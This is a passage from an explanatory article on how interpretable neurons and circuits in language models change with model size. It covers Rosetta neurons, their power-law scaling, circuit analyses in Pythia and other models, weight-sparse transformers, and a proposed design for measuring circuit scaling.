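| Little change | Parts of speech, compound words | Even the smallest model has learned the property |

The first and third explanations come from the quantization model, in which language models learn the most used skills first. Detecting a compound word seems to take several neurons. In the one-billion-parameter model, three neurons in one layer responded to "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases. The unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations detected "social security" almost perfectly.

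Neuron splitting can make a larger model look worse on probes that read a single neuron. Suppose a small model has one neuron that fires on all text in capitals and nothing else, and a large model has three that each fire on a different third of that text. A single-neuron probe gets an F1 of 1 in the small model. In the large model it finds only a third of the cases, so its F1 is 0.5, even though the large model makes finer distinctions. A property that takes more neurons to detect in a larger model has therefore not necessarily become harder to represent.

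The probes are also weak evidence of how much the model relies on a neuron. The French neuron whose removal raised the loss on French text by 8% was in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons. In the largest model, which has about 524,000, switching off one neuron raised the loss by 0.2%. The effect shrank about 40-fold while the number of neurons grew about 43-fold. Two neurons are too few to establish a law, and the larger model may have more backups. But they show that a neuron in a larger model can predict a feature better even though removing it does less damage.

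### Neurons that recur in other models

Probes find only the properties researchers thought to look for. Another approach is to look for neurons that behave alike in separately trained models, on the assumption that they reflect something about the text rather than an accident of training. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. Between 1% and 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they had a close counterpart in the other models, and most of these had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later followed five such models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, over 80% of them remained universal at later stages, and removing them significantly raised the loss.

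Dravid and colleagues call a neuron a Rosetta neuron if its activation pattern recurs in an independently trained model, and they studied how these neurons change with model size. To find them, they ran about 10 million tokens of text through two models of similar size and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models.

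A neuron in one model and a neuron in another counted as a pair only if each was the other's best match. Suppose neuron 1 in model A correlates best with neuron 7 in model B, at 0.6, but neuron 7 correlates best with neuron 3 in model A, at 0.9. Neuron 1 then has no match. Neurons 3 and 7 form a pair if neuron 7 is also neuron 3's best match.

They repeated this for models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of Rosetta neurons, R, grew as a power of the number of neurons, N:

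R = c × N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

If the number of Rosetta neurons grows as the total number of neurons to the power 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10.5 times as many Rosetta neurons (50^0.6), and their share falls to about a fifth of what it was. For example, if 2,000 of a small model's 40,000 neurons (5%) are Rosetta neurons, then about 21,000 of a large model's two million (about 1%) are. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.7, the count would grow about 7-fold and 15-fold instead.

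The exponent is smaller when measured against parameters, which grow faster than neurons. Across the models in the study, the number of neurons varies about 50-fold and the number of parameters 300-fold, so an exponent of 0.6 for neurons corresponds to roughly 0.4 for parameters.

The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons could be each other's best match and still be only weakly correlated. Dravid and colleagues ran two controls to check for this. Untrained models produced very few matches, and the number showed no trend with model size. When they shuffled the text positions in one of two trained models, so that the activations no longer lined up, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. When they also accepted pairs in which each neuron was among the other's top few matches, the counts rose but the exponents stayed in a similar range. The growth therefore comes from what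 the models have learned.

The power law is less certain than the fits suggest. Every fit has an R² of around 0.99, meaning that it accounts for about 99% of the variation, but some of the curves have only three or four points, and a straight line on logarithmic axes easily fits three rising points. The comparison of Pythia with OPT is the strongest case because it has six points. Image models gave similar exponents, except for DINOv3, in which the number of Rosetta neurons did not rise steadily with size. DINOv3's training puts extra constraints on its intermediate layers, so the law may depend on how developers train a model.

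### A budget for clean neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model of how a network divides its neurons among features. They assume superposition, with more features than neurons, and set the importance of the r-th most important feature to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1.

Each feature has an isolation score, s, measured on the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly. The score is the variation in that neuron's activation that comes from the feature, divided by the variation that comes from everything else. A score of 3 means the feature accounts for three-quarters of the neuron's variation, and a score of 0 means no neuron isolates the feature.

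A cleaner neuron gives later layers a less noisy reading of the feature, but with diminishing returns. The model gives isolation a value of log(1 + s), which is the standard formula for how much information a noisy signal carries. It also assumes that the total variation in activations grows in proportion to the number of neurons, which limits the sum of the scores. The network then has to choose the scores that

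maximize the sum of r^(−β) × log(1 + s_r), while the sum of s_r stays within κN

Here κ is a constant. At the best division, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. The value of a little more is r^(−β)/(1 + s_r). If r₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out, so that s = 0 there, this value must equal r₀^(−β), which gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

Adding up these scores from rank 1 to r₀ gives approximately r₀^β/(β − 1) when r₀ is large. The sum has to equal κN, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). A feature produces a Rosetta neuron if its score exceeds some threshold τ, because the same feature then dominates a neuron in both models. Setting s_r = τ gives the last rank that qualifies:

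r_τ = r₀ / (1 + τ)^(1/β)

This is a fixed fraction of r₀, so the number of Rosetta neurons also grows as N^(1/β). The table shows an example with β = 2, κ = 1 and a threshold of 3.

| | 10,000 neurons | 1 million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank at which isolation runs out | 101 | 1,001 |
| Rosetta neurons | 50 | 500 |
| Share of all neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Isolation score of the tenth feature | 101 | 10,019 |

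A model with a hundred times as many neurons has ten times as many Rosetta neurons, as expected from an exponent of 1/2. The last row shows a second prediction, that features that already had a clean neuron get a much cleaner one, while a growing number of unimportant features share the remaining neurons. Dravid and colleagues call this the neuron polarization effect.

The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between 2.0 and 1.4, but nobody has measured β separately, so the agreement on the exponent does not test the model. The quantization model allows a rough check. In it, the use of skills falls as 1/k^(1+α), and a loss exponent of 0.34 would make this power 1.34. If importance fell at the same rate, the number of Rosetta neurons would grow as N^0.75, slightly faster than measured. But importance need not fall at the same rate as use. The assumption that features outnumber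 neurons is also disputed, as the argument over Cammarata's essay showed.

### Are the shared neurons more selective?

Polarization is the better test because the model predicts it without any fitting. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity in language models by comparing each neuron's output vector with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and calculating the excess kurtosis of the similarities. This number is zero when the similarities follow a bell curve and large when a few tokens stand out. The average rose with model size among Pythia's Rosetta neurons but stayed near zero among its other neurons. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same trend.

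High kurtosis shows that a neuron mainly promotes a few tokens, but those tokens may be unrelated, such as "John" and "tornado". Low kurtosis is also ambiguous, because a neuron in an early layer may have a clear function that works through later layers without directly promoting any particular token. The J-lens accounts for the effect of later layers, but this measure doesn't. The result is therefore good evidence that Rosetta neurons become more selective in their direct effect on tokens, but weak evidence that the other neurons mix unrelated features.

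For image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron had one feature in common. As models grew, the share of neurons that passed this test rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among other neurons. In a separate test of its accuracy, GPT-5.4 looked at a neuron's top images and predicted which of ten new images would activate that neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

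Rosetta neurons in larger language models also respond to more specialized text. For each neuron, the researchers took the 20 passages that activated it most and scored each type of text by dividing its share of those passages by its share of the whole collection. Code makes up about 12% of the tokens, so a score of 2 for code would mean that about 24% of the top passages were code. As Pythia models grew, the scores for code and mathematics rose, while those for general prose and conversation fell. Randomly chosen neurons outside the Rosetta group showed no such shift.

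All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the larger ones were not trained on more code. The finding fits Cammarata's observation that neurons in larger image models represent narrower categories. However, the mathematics category contains only one collection of exercises, so a neuron could respond to their format without helping to solve them.

### One neuron as a JavaScript filter

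As a practical test, Dravid and colleagues used one Rosetta neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in six programming languages. They had chosen the neuron beforehand, based on its activity on other text. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. They then trained GPT-2 further on the selected code and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript.

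| How they selected the code | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| A non-Rosetta neuron that responds to JavaScript | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| A Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| The true labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The Rosetta neuron does nearly as well as the true labels, while the other neuron often picked PHP, another language for building websites. This is impressive for a single neuron without any training, but the comparison covers only one neuron of each kind. The researchers also knew how much JavaScript to look for, which someone filtering an unknown collection would not. Recognizing a programming language is also much easier than writing a program in it.

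### Circuits in models of different sizes

Rosetta neurons recur across models, but matching them doesn't connect them to a particular ability. Circuit analysis starts from an ability. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The others were to choose a pronoun of the right gender, a year that comes after a given one, and a verb that agrees with its subject.

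The circuit for the names has three steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies "Mary" to the output or suppresses the repeated name. Models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters all used broadly these steps, with small differences. For example, the smallest model did not use one type of head that the others used to detect repetition.

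The heads that carry out the steps are less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do the task. A circuit can therefore keep its form while its components change, which is encouraging for applying findings from small models to larger ones. However, a list of important heads may become outdated with further training.

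Tigges and colleagues counted the heads and feed-forward blocks in the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 for the pronoun task, 0.72 for both the name and verb tasks, and 0.9 for the year task. Nearly all the models ended up doing the tasks about equally well, so better performance doesn't explain the growth.

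These correlations are weak evidence. The Pythia family has only six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the correlation for years does. A correlation also doesn't give the exponent, which determines how fast circuits grow with model size. If circuit size grew as the 0.2 power of the number of parameters, it would only double between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, yet its correlation with model size would still be 0.93. If it grew in proportion to the number of parameters, it would increase 40-fold, and the correlation would be 1.

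*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuit for induction, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, doesn't seem to grow as models get larger. It used between 3 and 11 attention heads in every model tested.

| Model | Heads in the induction circuit | Heads in the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3 to 6 | 144 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 11 | 384 |
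| Pythia, 1 billion | 3 | 128 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 3 | 256 |
| OLMoE, 1 billion active of 7 billion | 4 | 256 |

The circuit appears to shrink from 11 heads in the smaller Pythia model to 3 in the larger one partly because each head in the larger model is four times as wide. The 11 heads have a combined width of 704 dimensions and the 3 heads 768, so by total width the two circuits are about the same size.

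Other abilities take many more heads. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and then ask for the label of a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads attach the type of each sentence to its label. About 90 more find and copy the labels of sentences that match the new one, and roughly two dozen counteract a bias towards the most recent label. Together, these make up more than a tenth of the model's 1,152 heads. Each head raises an answer's score by a small amount at most, so the model needs many of them even though one is enough to tell the two types of sentence apart. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of component in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

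### Many circuits for one ability

All these counts assume that an ability has one circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was again to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier. They varied how common the tokens were and searched for circuits three times in each condition, which gave 75 circuits. The search tests connections between components one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output.

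The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches under the same condition found different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that a search finds one of many equally good circuits. A count from a single search therefore depends partly on chance and partly on the words in the test.

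How researchers test the circuit can matter even more. Some studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those that the search rejected. This can leave much of the model running, which makes the circuit look smaller and more complete than it is. It raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections that the search selected.

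### Training models to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the models instead of the method of searching for circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and forced most weights to zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

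They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at or below 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation) when everything else in the model was fixed at its average. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on general code.

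The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head in a later layer then finds the opening mark and copies its type. A circuit for closing brackets averages the number of open brackets over the text so far. This suggested that long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and they did, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The result strongly supports the explanation, which predicted the error before the researchers had seen it.

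When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its loss fell and its circuits got smaller. In Pythia, the trend is for circuits to get larger as models grow. The number of components an ability needs therefore depends on the constraints on a model's weights, as well as on the ability and the model's size.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. In follow-up work, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

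### What nobody has measured

None of these studies gives the number of components an ability needs as a function of model size, for many abilities at once.

| Study | What it compares across sizes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons needed to read over 100 properties | Evidence that the model uses them, and a fitted law |
| Dravid and colleagues | All neurons that recur in other models | A link to any particular ability |
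| Tigges and colleagues | Circuits for four simple tasks | An exponent, and harder tasks |
| *Spectral Probe-Circuits* | Circuits for induction | Other abilities |
| Gao and colleagues | Average circuit size over 20 tasks | A law for each task, and ordinary large models |

As of early December 2026, no newer work appears to have filled the gap. A study that did would fit a curve for each ability:

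C = c × N^γ

C is the size of the smallest circuit sufficient for the ability, N is the number of neurons in the model, and c and γ are constants for that ability. If an ability takes 100 neurons in a model with 40,000, the exponent γ determines how many it takes in a model with two million.

| γ | Neurons needed | Share of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.005% |
| 0.6 | about 1,050 | 0.05% |
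| 1 | 5,000 | 0.25% |

The quantization model implies an exponent of 0 because its skills have a fixed size, while the resource model implies 1 because each subtask keeps its share of the neurons. The middle row uses the exponent for Rosetta neurons, though there is no particular reason for circuits to share it.

### Designing the study

The models should come from one family and share their training data, as the Pythia models do. The tasks should cover grammar, sentiment, entailment, recall and arithmetic. They should all use the same answer format, so that no task's answers carry more information than another's. The words in the tests should be about equally common, because circuits for rare tokens are larger.

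The researchers would have to decide what "enough" means. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses the smallest circuit for each task whose faithfulness exceeds 0.85. This works better than giving every task a circuit of the same size. With fixed sizes, the circuit for one task could also do arithmetic reasonably well, probably because it included connections the task didn't need. This happened less when the size was adapted to the task.

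A relative threshold requires higher accuracy from the circuits of more capable models. Suppose a small model scores 60% on a two-choice task and a large one scores 90%. To keep 80% of the margin over guessing, the small model's circuit must score 58% and the large model's must score 82%. The study should therefore report two curves, one with the threshold set at the same share of each model's margin over guessing and one with it set at the same absolute score.

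The result also depends on the unit counted. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found circuits averaging 2,242 neurons or 226 sparse-autoencoder features, with similar necessity and specificity. If the ratio of neurons to features were always about ten to one, the choice of unit would change c but not γ. However, the ratio ranged from 8 to 19 depending on their cut-offs, and it could easily change with model size. Heads vary in width, so it would be safer to count their parameters or channels too.

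Each circuit should pass tests of sufficiency, necessity and specificity on new examples, with random sets of the same size for comparison. The tests should keep only the selected connections. Researchers should also repeat every search and report the range of circuit sizes and the core that most searches share.

Searches that learn which parts of a model to keep need an extra check, because they can select parts that have a larger effect on the answer than the full model does. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) copied part of Qwen2.5-0.5B's final internal state from a run on one film review into a run on another with the opposite sentiment. Copying a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state. This can happen because the rest of the state pushes the answer the other way. They traced most of the excess to training that rewards a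 larger effect, and it largely disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input instead. Searches for small circuits should likewise aim to match the full model's output, since they may otherwise select a few components that can force the right answer but don't normally produce it.

The study would also need more than one model of each size, because chance affects what a model learns. Suppose measured circuit sizes typically vary by a factor of two between otherwise identical models. Testing one model at each of six sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over a 50-fold range, would then estimate γ to about ±0.4, enough to tell 0 from 1. Five models at each size would reduce the uncertainty to about ±0.2, still too much to tell 0.5 from 0.7.
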